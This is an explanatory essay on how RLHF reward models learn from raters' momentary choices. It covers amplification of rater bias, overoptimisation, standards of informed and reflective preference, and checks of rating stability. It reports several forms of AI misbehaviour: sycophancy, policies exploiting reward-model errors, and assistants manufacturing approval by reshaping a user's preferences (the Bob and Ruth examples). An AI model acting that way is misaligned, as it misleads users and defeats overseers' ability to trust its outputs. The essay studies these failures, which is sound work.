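# Reward models trained on raters' momentary preferences: how they fail, and what filtering and reflection achieve

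## How a rater's choice becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. It grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) argue that RLHF is appealing because success is hard to define and measure for many tasks, and a badly chosen reward formula rewards behaviour that usually goes along with success but has no value in itself. Asking people which of two results they prefer avoids having to write the formula.

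In rough outline, chatbot developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, so that it can score any new answer. Then they train the chatbot itself, which researchers call the policy, to produce answers that score highly.

A reward model is trained on momentary preferences, meaning what raters favour when rating, without further thought, checking or knowledge of consequences. An endorsed preference is what the same person would still favour after reflecting, learning the relevant facts or seeing how things turned out. The two often agree. Where they differ, training follows the momentary preference, and even a modest tendency among raters can affect nearly everything the policy writes.

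### What the rater sees

A rater usually sees a prompt or a short conversation with two answers below it and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes the common variants. Some screens offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while others use eight points so that the rater has to favor one answer. Before training, developers generally reduce the rating to a single bit that records which answer was preferred, so "far better" and "slightly better" are recorded the same way. Consumer products collect looser versions, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the other one, and both may be wrong.

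Professional raters get guidance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes a screening test, an onboarding process, detailed written instructions and a chat room for questions. The raters who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported 72% agreement in its training data. The researchers on that project agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed together, which raters at work do not normally get to do.

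According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the record available to an outside analyst typically contains the prompt, the two answers and the label, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a rater's ID. It usually lacks time on task, workload and what the rater had just been reading.

The label also leaves out the consequences of the answer, and this omission matters more here. Suppose a user asks whether to see a doctor about a mole that has changed shape. One answer says that most such changes are harmless and not worth worrying about, and the other says to have it looked at this week. The rater, who is often a paid worker and not the person with the mole, finds the first answer kinder and chooses it. The label stays the same whatever then happens to the user.

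### From choices to scores

To turn clicks into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

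If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater prefers either one is 50%. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is about 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of fitting such scores. Developers take a language model already fine-tuned on example answers and add a final layer that outputs one number. For each preference pair, the formula then assigns a probability P to the rater's choice. Training adjusts the model to make these probabilities as high as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over all the pairs.

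Suppose pairs of answers differ only in a friendly opening line, and raters choose the friendly version 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when the formula also gives 60%, which happens at a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The fitting procedure can represent the split only as this gap, so the gap is the same whether raters split because the answers were nearly equal, because they wanted different things, because some were tired, or because their ratings change from day to day.

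### From scores to behaviour

A policy that pursued the score alone could drift into text that the reward model had never seen and scored badly by accident. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy maximises

average reward − beta × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log of how much more probable each answer has become. A large beta holds the policy close to where it started. (The notation is treacherous: some papers write the penalty as 1/beta, so that a large beta there means harder optimisation.)

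This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Divide the objective by beta, move the reward inside the logarithm, and what remains is the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is that distribution:

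new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(r/beta) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows which responses training favours and how strongly. Because the reward is divided by beta and then exponentiated, a small difference in reward between two responses can greatly change their relative probabilities.

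Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from the same paper, avoids a separate reward model by solving the formula for the reward. The reward is then beta times the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability before training, and DPO fits it to the preference pairs with the loss described above. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single answers marked desirable or undesirable (a preference pair supplies one of each). It raises or lowers the same log-ratio relative to a reference point, depending on the mark.

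### How far a 60% lean goes

The friendly opening line has a reward gap of 0.405. Rafailov and colleagues used beta = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising. At 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds that an answer has the friendly opening by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. If half of the starting model's answers had it, the odds go from 1:1 to 58:1, so about 98% of the new policy's answers have it. If only one in ten had it, the odds go from 1:9 to 6.4:1, a share of about 86.5%.

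| Raters choose the feature | Beta | Odds multiply by | Share starting at 50% | Share starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 86.5% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 53% | 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 27% |
| 53% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 56% | 12% |

Raters as a group slightly preferred a friendly opening, but at the lower beta they get one nearly every time, which no rater asked for. Agreement checks would hardly reveal the preference, because two raters who each choose the friendly opening 60% of the time agree on only 52% of such pairs, barely more than chance.

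The 53% rows come from a case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through. If one rating in five came from people under strain, and strain moved their choices 15 percentage points towards validating answers, the pooled preference would shift from 50% to 53% and the fitted gap would be 0.12. Their values are illustrative, and they have no data on how often this happens. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the three-point shift, because averaging only cancels errors that point in random directions and this one always points the same way.

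The example assumes that, for each prompt, the feature is independent of everything else the reward model rewards, so an answer's other merits are distributed the same way among answers with the feature and answers without it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, in general, the feature becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/beta) is larger over the starting answers that have it than over those that lack it. The odds of the feature are multiplied by the ratio of the first average to the second, which equals 58 only under independence.

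Without independence, the result can be quite different and even reverse direction. Suppose nine in ten friendly answers beat a plain answer 60% of the time, while the tenth is badly wrong and loses 99 times in 100. The average reward of the friendly answers is then slightly below that of the plain ones. If the penalty is so heavy that the policy hardly moves, friendliness becomes a little rarer. At beta = 0.1, the policy drops the bad tenth and multiplies the odds of a friendly opening by about 52. Comparing average rewards is therefore reliable only for predicting the effect of light optimisation.

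The effect also depends on how often the starting model gives a friendly opening to each prompt. If half of the prompts always drew one and the other half never did, the overall share would start at 50% and stay there, because no prompt would offer both kinds of answer. Shapira and colleagues observe the same about knowledge. If the starting model almost always gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, the reward has very little to amplify.

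They also tested the prediction. They took prompts in which the user voices a mistaken belief and sorted them by whether a reward model, on average, scored agreeing answers above correcting ones. Then they applied best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. As N grew, agreement became more frequent on prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average, and less frequent on the others. So the optimisation amplifies the reward model's existing bias, whether that is towards agreement or correction.

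### Trivial and unendorsed targets

Two different kinds of thing can earn reward that they should not.

A trivial target is a surface feature that earns reward without adding anything the rater wanted. For example, someone asks how long to boil an egg, and the model answers with a bold heading and three bullet points. This may happen because raters liked structured answers to complicated questions, where the structure helped, and the reward model learned to score bullet points highly everywhere. Length and favourite words can become trivial targets in the same way.

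An unendorsed target is a substantive quality that earns reward even though the rater would reject it on reflection. Reassurance in the answer about the mole is an example. The rater wanted reassurance at that moment, so the reward model correctly predicts the choice. The rater would reverse it only if they knew what a changing mole can mean or later heard from the user. Sycophancy (agreeing with, flattering or validating a user who needed correction) is another unendorsed target, and it led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 GPT-4o update.

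The distinction between trivial and unendorsed targets is not perfectly sharp, since a longer answer is sometimes what the rater wanted, but it matters when repairing a reward model. A developer can test for a trivial target by adding the feature to an answer without changing its substance and checking whether the score changes. This test can't reveal an unendorsed target, because the quality is part of the substance and the raters' own choices support it. Lambert describes verbosity and formatting habits as easier to detect and mitigate than sycophancy, which he traces to human tendencies that labelling instructions seldom cover.

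### Overoptimisation

A reward model also makes errors, and a policy trained hard to maximise its reward learns to exploit them. This leads to overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned early on that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models'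 scores kept rising.

For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the curve d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL distance and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so going twice as far as the peak removes the entire gain. The curve, fitted on N up to 1,000, still held at 60,000. In the reinforcement learning runs, the penalty for drifting acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though the authors warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

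Leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same rise and fall in quality for methods like DPO, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not fix this and may have made it worse.

How far a developer can safely optimize against a reward model depends on the amount of preference data, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). In the paper's analysis, the achievable gain grows as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL distance. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by only 2.3, so they justify raising K by only that much. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted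 the predicted dependence on data well, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The labels again came from a model, this one with 70 billion parameters, and nobody has yet tested the law on human preferences.

That substitution limits what the curves can show. The gold model defines true quality, so a fall in its score shows only where the smaller reward model failed to copy it. Gao and colleagues found that more data and a larger reward model reduce those errors. But a gold model trained on the choices of people who like bullet points and reassurance will score both highly, and its score can keep rising as the policy tells more users not to worry about the mole.

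## Choosing what the reward should stand for

Even if a reward model predicted raters' choices perfectly, those choices might not be the right thing to copy. A developer has to decide what the model should copy before collecting data, because that decision determines whom to ask, when to ask them, and what they should know when they answer.

Suppose Ruth, a school cook, plans to resign and put her savings into a café. She describes the plan to an assistant, adds that she is very excited, and gets two answers. In the first, the assistant praises her courage and urges her to go ahead. In the second, it suggests running a Saturday market stall before she resigns. Suppose also that seven in ten such cafés earn their owners a modest living, that the other three lose everything the owner put in, and that a stall would show within a few months which kind hers is likely to be. Ruth does not know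 any of this.

### Four verdicts on one plan

If Ruth chooses straight away, she picks the praise. That is her momentary preference, and an ordinary preference pair records it.

If she first learns the odds and what a stall would show her, she picks the stall. She still wants the café just as much, but she now sees a cheap way to avoid a three-in-ten chance of ruin.

Suppose Ruth has a quiet week to think about why she wants the café, but learns no new facts. She concludes that she could live with failing but not with never having tried, so she picks the praise again, this time for a considered reason. Someone else might realise during the same week that she had been fishing for compliments. Reflection can change what Ruth makes of the facts she has, but it can't give her the odds, so her choice after reflection may differ from the one she would make with full information. It also need not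 be any sterner than her first choice.

The remaining possibility is to ask Ruth two years later. If she followed the praise and the café makes a living, she is glad of that answer, but if it fails, she wishes she had followed the other one. Her verdict therefore depends partly on luck, and averaging over many users does not fix this. If everyone in Ruth's position opened a café and then rated the two answers, 70% would favour the praise. The fitted reward gap would be ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which at beta = 0.1 would multiply the odds of praise by about 4,800. The policy would urge nearly everybody to go ahead, and three in ten would lose their savings, although they would have chosen the stall had they known the odds. Choices between two answers show how many people were pleased, but not how much each stood to lose. The successful owners also never see how they would have done had they started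 with a stall.

| Standard | What Ruth has when she chooses | Her choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary choice | The two answers | Praise | Her mood and her ignorance both count |
| Full information | The odds, and what a stall would reveal | Stall | Someone must select the facts and get them right |
| Further reflection | A week to think, no new facts | Praise, in her case | Thinking does not correct missing facts |
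| Verdict after the outcome | Two years of running a café | Praise, seven times in ten | Luck counts, and she has seen only one path |

Researchers have tried to approximate the outcome standard by simulating consequences for raters, and the reflective standard by interviewing people before they judge. The table assumes that Ruth does the rating herself. If a paid rater chooses for her, the developer also needs to say whose knowledge and whose values count under every standard.

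### What a fully informed adviser would want

Philosophers have developed the full-information standard in detail as an account of what is good for a person. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, notes that people often find in hindsight that their wants reflected ignorance, confusion or lack of thought. He imagines A+, a version of an actual person A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his own constitution, history and circumstances. Something is good for A if it satisfies what A+ would want A to seek, were he in A's position.

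The wording matters because A+ might want very different things for himself than for A. For instance, A+ already has all the information, so he doesn't need more, but he may well want A to look for some.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to drink clear fluids instead. On Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make the fluids good for him and also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. So a developer who wanted to know what was good for Lonnie would learn more from studying dehydration than from asking thirsty travellers what they want.

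A+ also reasons without error, so he combines full information with idealised reflection, and no rater comes close to that. Railton points out that such preferences are hard to measure, since giving someone all this knowledge may change the psychology one wanted to consult, and even reflecting on a preference tends to alter it. He takes this as a reason for caution but keeps the idea of a person's real interests.

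Railton also considers whether A+ would have definite desires at all. We can often tell how one correction would change a desire, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A long series of such corrections might lead to A+, but only if their order doesn't affect the final result, which Railton admits is a big "if".

David Sobel's 1994 paper *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* argues against the idea of such an adviser. To compare possible lives, the adviser would have to know firsthand what each is like. But some experiences depend on not knowing the alternatives, such as life in a closed religious community for someone who has never seen another way to live. An adviser who knows the other lives can't have that experience as the believer has it. Ruth's adviser would have to know the café both as a hopeful beginner and as someone who has watched it fail. If one mind can't hold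 all this knowledge at once, the theory relies on an adviser who could not exist.

Connie Rosati's 1995 objection is about authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A Ruth who had vividly imagined every possible career might care about very different things, and the actual Ruth could reasonably ask why this stranger's wishes should guide her. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), Rosati also argues that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, although people hold ideals that conflict with their motives. Ruth may want to be braver than she is, for example. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are part of a person's motivation, so the adviser can take them into account. That seems right, though the adviser might give up those ideals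 after learning everything else.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues for a further limit on what an adviser could sensibly recommend. On this view, my informed self cannot want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want, and whether it would be irrational depends on how I could come to want it. Suppose Ruth's adviser knows that the landlord will soon sell the building, but nobody can tell Ruth. It would be irrational for her to drop the café for no reason she could see. Similarly, a good recommendation from an assistant needs reasons the user can follow.

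These objections are much stronger against a complete ideal than against a single correction. Ruth is still recognisably herself after she learns how often cafés fail, and the milk case needs only that kind of correction. A developer who puts relevant figures on the rating screen can therefore ignore most of the dispute, but one who claims to predict what a wholly enlightened user would want has to address it.

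### Scoring a whole course of interaction

Ruth may consult the assistant for months, and her preferences may change as she does. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a way to judge the whole course of such an interaction. At each step t their model contains the state of the world, the person's preferences θ_t, her beliefs, the system's action and the way the system presents things to her. The record of all these from the start to the final step T is a trajectory, τ. Their condition of reflective endorsement is

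J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of the trajectory. D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with the trajectory when she looks back on it at the end. It is high if she would judge some readily available change to the trajectory to be better, and low if she stably endorses what happened. The developer sets ε_refl, the maximum acceptable dissatisfaction.

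This formula restricts which policies a developer may use, while the system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole trajectory. Once dissatisfaction is under the limit, the system gets no reward just for reducing it further.

Comparing the advice with an available alternative is better than asking Ruth whether she is pleased. She may think the assistant should have mentioned the stall even if her café succeeds, and she may endorse sound advice even if the café fails through bad luck.

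But the result depends on when T falls. Ruth might reject the whole venture during a miserable first winter and endorse it five years later. Kanwal and Tran use a fixed endpoint for simplicity and mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a period. They leave open how to determine D_refl and which parts of a trajectory count as changeable. They also divide preferences into layers, from passing urges through goals and identity to lasting values, but do not settle how to combine them in the final judgement. The paper is a theoretical sketch with no experiments, so it gives developers a list of things to specify but no tested training method.

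### Manufactured approval

An assistant could leave Ruth satisfied at time T by giving her better advice or by changing her. Suppose the café fails, and for the next year the assistant tells her that money never mattered to her and that losing it made her braver. If she comes to feel that way, D_refl falls to almost nothing even though her savings are still gone.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem with a model in which a system's actions can change the reward function a person uses to judge those actions. In one example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first values each showing at −100, but a single showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each one at +100.

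Suppose the system shows him three. They total −300 by his original preferences, −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 by his preferences at each moment, and +300 by his final preferences, because the converted Bob approves even of the showing that converted him. A system that maximises final approval therefore has an incentive to convert him even if it can act only once, while one that maximises the sum of his moment-by-moment approval needs three steps before converting him brings the total above zero.

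Using only Bob's original preferences can cause what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the developer collects the data, the system will try to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind by chance. Following original preferences can also push people into lives they come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him at it while he was miserable.

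They class standard RLHF as close to maximising final approval, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A policy can therefore increase its reward through anything that wins the rater over, including flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts. They also list RLHF among methods that optimise only one step ahead. This short horizon rules out slow manipulation over many conversations, but not persuasion within a single answer.

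Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each. A developer could judge the system by the preferences the person would have developed without it, but then the system could not help anyone develop better ones. A developer could instead name one set of preferences as correct, as the full-information standard does. This requires a value judgement, and pursuing the chosen preferences can still change the person into someone who no longer holds them, as with the poet. Under the most cautious objective, a policy is acceptable only if the person, in every preference state they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that condition.

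These are toy examples built to prove that such failures can happen, and they don't show how often real assistants manufacture approval. But the analysis assumes the system knows exactly what the person prefers in every state, so the problem would remain even if developers could measure preferences perfectly.

Kanwal and Tran respond to manipulation with further limits on the system. One requires that errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not grow, on average. Another caps how far and how fast her preferences may move away from a baseline, the preferences she would have developed under some other policy. If the assistant persuades Ruth that nobody could have foreseen the café's failure, it breaks the limit on false beliefs. If it only makes her care less about money, she need not believe anything false, and the cap on influence is the main safeguard left. What the cap allows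 depends on the baseline, which could be Ruth's preferences without an assistant or with a good human adviser. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting. Whatever the baseline, a cap tight enough to stop the assistant from talking Ruth out of her regrets might also stop it from helping her become more realistic.

### What choices cannot reveal

To use ordinary momentary choices with the mistakes removed instead, a developer would need a way to identify the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what a person wants from the errors she makes in pursuing it.

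Suppose a reward function R represents what a person wants, and a planner p turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward. The observer in this proof already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more of her choices would not help identify R.

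Ruth's choice of praise has several possible explanations. She may want praise and choose what she wants. She may want honest advice but find flattery hard to resist. Her choices don't even rule out the implausible explanation that she wants criticism and systematically chooses the opposite of what she wants.

The same ambiguity affects the friendly opening that raters chose 60% of the time. They may value it at the fitted gap of 0.405 and make no systematic mistake. Or they may, on reflection, consider it a defect worth −0.5, while its immediate charm adds 0.905. Both accounts predict the same 60%, so no amount of fitting to those choices can show which is right.

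A preference for simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. An explanation that reverses both what Ruth wants and how she pursues it needs only a slightly longer program, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. Another absurd explanation, that Ruth values doing exactly what she does and so never makes mistakes, is close to the simplest possible.

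A believable account of human bias probably takes a longer program, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts and when. This part of the argument is informal, and the authors call it a conjecture. The simplicity results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could always invent a language in which the right answer is short.

To choose between explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about what people want or what counts as acting rationally. People make them constantly when they interpret one another. Asking Ruth which of her choices were mistakes is sensible, but her answer is more behaviour to interpret. Even the order of the questions can shift people's judgements of their own values. The developer still has to assume that her answer is a better guide than her original choices.

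Any filter that claims to remove errors from preference data depends on a rule about what counts as an error, which someone has to supply. Suppose a developer deletes every pair in which the rater chose praise over a correct warning. The deletion guarantees that the remaining data will favour warnings, whatever the raters wanted. The filter might still be a good one. Few people would defend keeping ratings from someone who never read the answers, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions and enough data could largely suffice. But the developer should state the rule openly and defend it on grounds other than the filtered data.

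### The case for the momentary choice

The momentary choice has a large practical advantage because someone can observe it. When Ruth clicks, the developer has a label, whereas nobody can consult her fully informed self, and her café may take years to succeed or fail. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want developers to train some assistants for long-term well-being, but they accept that ordinary preference training works well when people can judge success at once, such as whether an explanation is clear or a piece of code works. They also point out that feedback about distant outcomes is sparse and noisy. If Ruth exchanges four hundred messages with the assistant before her café closes, it is hard to tell which of them contributed to the failure.

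Using the momentary choice also leaves the decision with the user. Ruth's own money and working life are at stake, and she knows things about both that café statistics don't include. A developer who instead uses the choice a better-informed Ruth would make has to decide what she would want, and may well project their own views onto her.

Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that if a system has an accurate model of what a person wants, and she pursues it imperfectly, the system can do better by its own measure by taking over her decisions. In their formalism, even failing to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her wants, because the formalism does not yet represent self-determination. A system that pursued an endorsed preference without separately respecting the person's choices could treat every human weakness as a reason to intervene.

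Respecting the user's own say is hard, however, when their requests conflict. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both requests are hers, so the developer still has to decide which one counts. Likewise, if Ruth had asked for blunt advice before describing her café, a reward based on her delight at praise would override that request. Holding the assistant to her request is much less paternalistic than holding it to a standard she never chose.

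Anderson and colleagues propose something similar. They want providers to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being, in which users can ask the assistant to carry out tasks, think with them or challenge them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. This addresses much of the worry about paternalism, though they report no trial of it. The risk of manufactured approval remains, because one of the outcomes they want to reward is less regret, and an assistant can reduce regret by consoling people as well as by advising them better.

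When a rater can check an answer on the screen, the momentary choice is often good enough, and replacing it would add cost and guesswork for little gain. For advice like the kind Ruth received, the developer has reason to use a better-informed or later judgement, and to compare it with what Ruth said she wanted before the assistant had much chance to influence her.

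## Checking whether the ratings are stable enough to learn from

Whichever standard a developer picks, a rating has to carry some information about the answers. If a rater prefers the answer praising Ruth's café on Monday and the one about the market stall on Thursday, without learning anything new in between, each choice is weak evidence of what she wants, even in the moment.

How much changes in ratings matter depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A, but each rater has a 10% chance of clicking the wrong answer at random. A then wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05, so the reward model still favours A, but less strongly. If the changes instead depend on something in the text, such as an alarming word, the reward model can learn to score answers by whether they contain that word.

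### Answers with no opinion behind them

Survey researchers have also run into this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often only weakly related. Many apparently had no view and gave an answer only because they were asked. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

A constructed preference is one a person puts together while answering, out of whatever seems relevant. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that many preferences are like this. People will choose A over B and then give B the higher score, or judge a treatment differently depending on whether they hear "90% survival" or "10% mortality". Their answers carry some information, because they do care about surviving, but they also depend on how the question is asked.

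Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply both ideas to the ratings behind reward models. They add a category for measurement artifacts, where the rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task. They accept that choosing the clearly better of two answers probably rests on a stable preference. They worry about ratings on harm, political neutrality, emotional support and other matters where raters have to weigh values.

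A non-attitude and a constructed preference can look identical in the data, because in both cases the rater gives a different answer the second time. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content.

### Running the checks

Asking raters to explain their choices is a poor substitute for these checks, because a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a settled preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online raters compare pairs of AI answers and then justify each choice. In a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Raters noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This doesn't prove that they would have chosen differently on a second try.

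The reward model's accuracy is also a weak indicator of label noise. When Wu reversed 10% of the training labels at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving in a small model once about 16% of labels were wrong and in a larger one at about 33%.

To check whether ratings are stable, the developer has to ask raters to judge some items again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. On a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

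Some of the repeated pairs should show their two answers in reverse order. A rater who picks the left-hand answer both times is choosing by position. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Other items should be repeated in different words that keep the same meaning. For example, "Is this response accurate and complete?" is not a valid rewording of "Is this response accurate?" because it adds a requirement. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend preparing equivalent versions of 10–15% of items and giving them either to different raters or to the same rater after a delay.

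A swapped or reworded item is also a repeat, so some raters would have changed their answer even without the swap or rewording. If 15% of raters reverse their answer on plain repeats and 25% do on swapped ones, order accounts for roughly 10 of the 25 percentage points and ordinary instability for the other 15.

The next step is to set a cut-off for how far repeated ratings can differ before they count as inconsistent. For scores out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a difference of up to 15 points as consistent, 16 to 30 as marginal and anything larger as inconsistent. For choices between two answers, any reversal counts as inconsistent, and someone choosing at random will agree with themselves about half the time. A developer can also calibrate the cut-off on items with an obvious answer, or set it at the smallest change that would alter the training label.

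Ghafouri and colleagues ask for at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone clicking at random but not to rank raters precisely. Suppose a developer drops anyone who repeats fewer than 14 of 20 choices. A rater who would repeat 80% of her choices in the long run has about a 9% chance of being dropped, and one who would repeat 60% has a 25% chance of being kept.

The next step depends on where the failures occur. If one rater fails on many items, the developer can review that person's ratings, then give them less weight or drop them. If many raters fail on the same item, the problem is probably in the item or the instructions. Two answers may also be so close that an attentive rater has no reason to favour either, in which case a reversal reflects a tie that an "unsure" button would record better.

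Recent projects outside preference tuning give some idea of how stable ratings are likely to be. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled a turn of phrase in research papers. Each saw 80 hidden repeats, and they gave the same label as before on 61 and 67 of them. One annotator also used the label "annoying" more often in a second batch, on a different day, so a developer should check for drift between sessions as well as for reversals.

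Some changes in a rater's labels are improvements. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators identified techniques of social influence and later relabelled some of the same material. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was modest, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it was higher for experts (0.51) than for non-experts (0.39). According to the paper, perfect agreement would have meant that the annotators had learned nothing.

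Very high stability can also be a reason for suspicion. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart, with repeated readings by language models. The expert divided the text in similar places each time but named the parts differently, while the models were more consistent. Shvets suggests that suspiciously stable "human" labels may have come from a model. The evidence comes from a single reader, but a rater who pastes every item into a chatbot could well score very highly on a repeat test.

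### How often ratings change

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked with various language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In the other, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues generated the prompts at eleven levels of harm and favoured borderline cases.

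The same person sometimes scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Neither figure measures only instability. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, a different score could mean that the rater liked one answer better.

The PluriHarms count has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four differ in ways that ought to affect the score. For instance, a request for students' personal details should look worse than one about how a school records grades, and raters scored it 23 points higher on average. By the paper's coding, 106 of the 240 large gaps were in the expected direction, so those raters were correctly distinguishing between the prompts.

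The three pairs judged equivalent are better evidence, though only one researcher made these judgements. In 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%), a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Gaps this large occurred in anywhere from 5% of comparisons, for two questions about executives' education, to 24%, for the reactor pair. Raters as a group also scored the "ignoring alarms" version 15 points higher, so either the wording swayed many of them or the two requests seemed less alike to them than to the researcher.

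Ghafouri and colleagues ran a stricter test in PRISM, keeping only cases where the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. In the 44 cases that remained, the ratings differed by an average of 35 points. They classed 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

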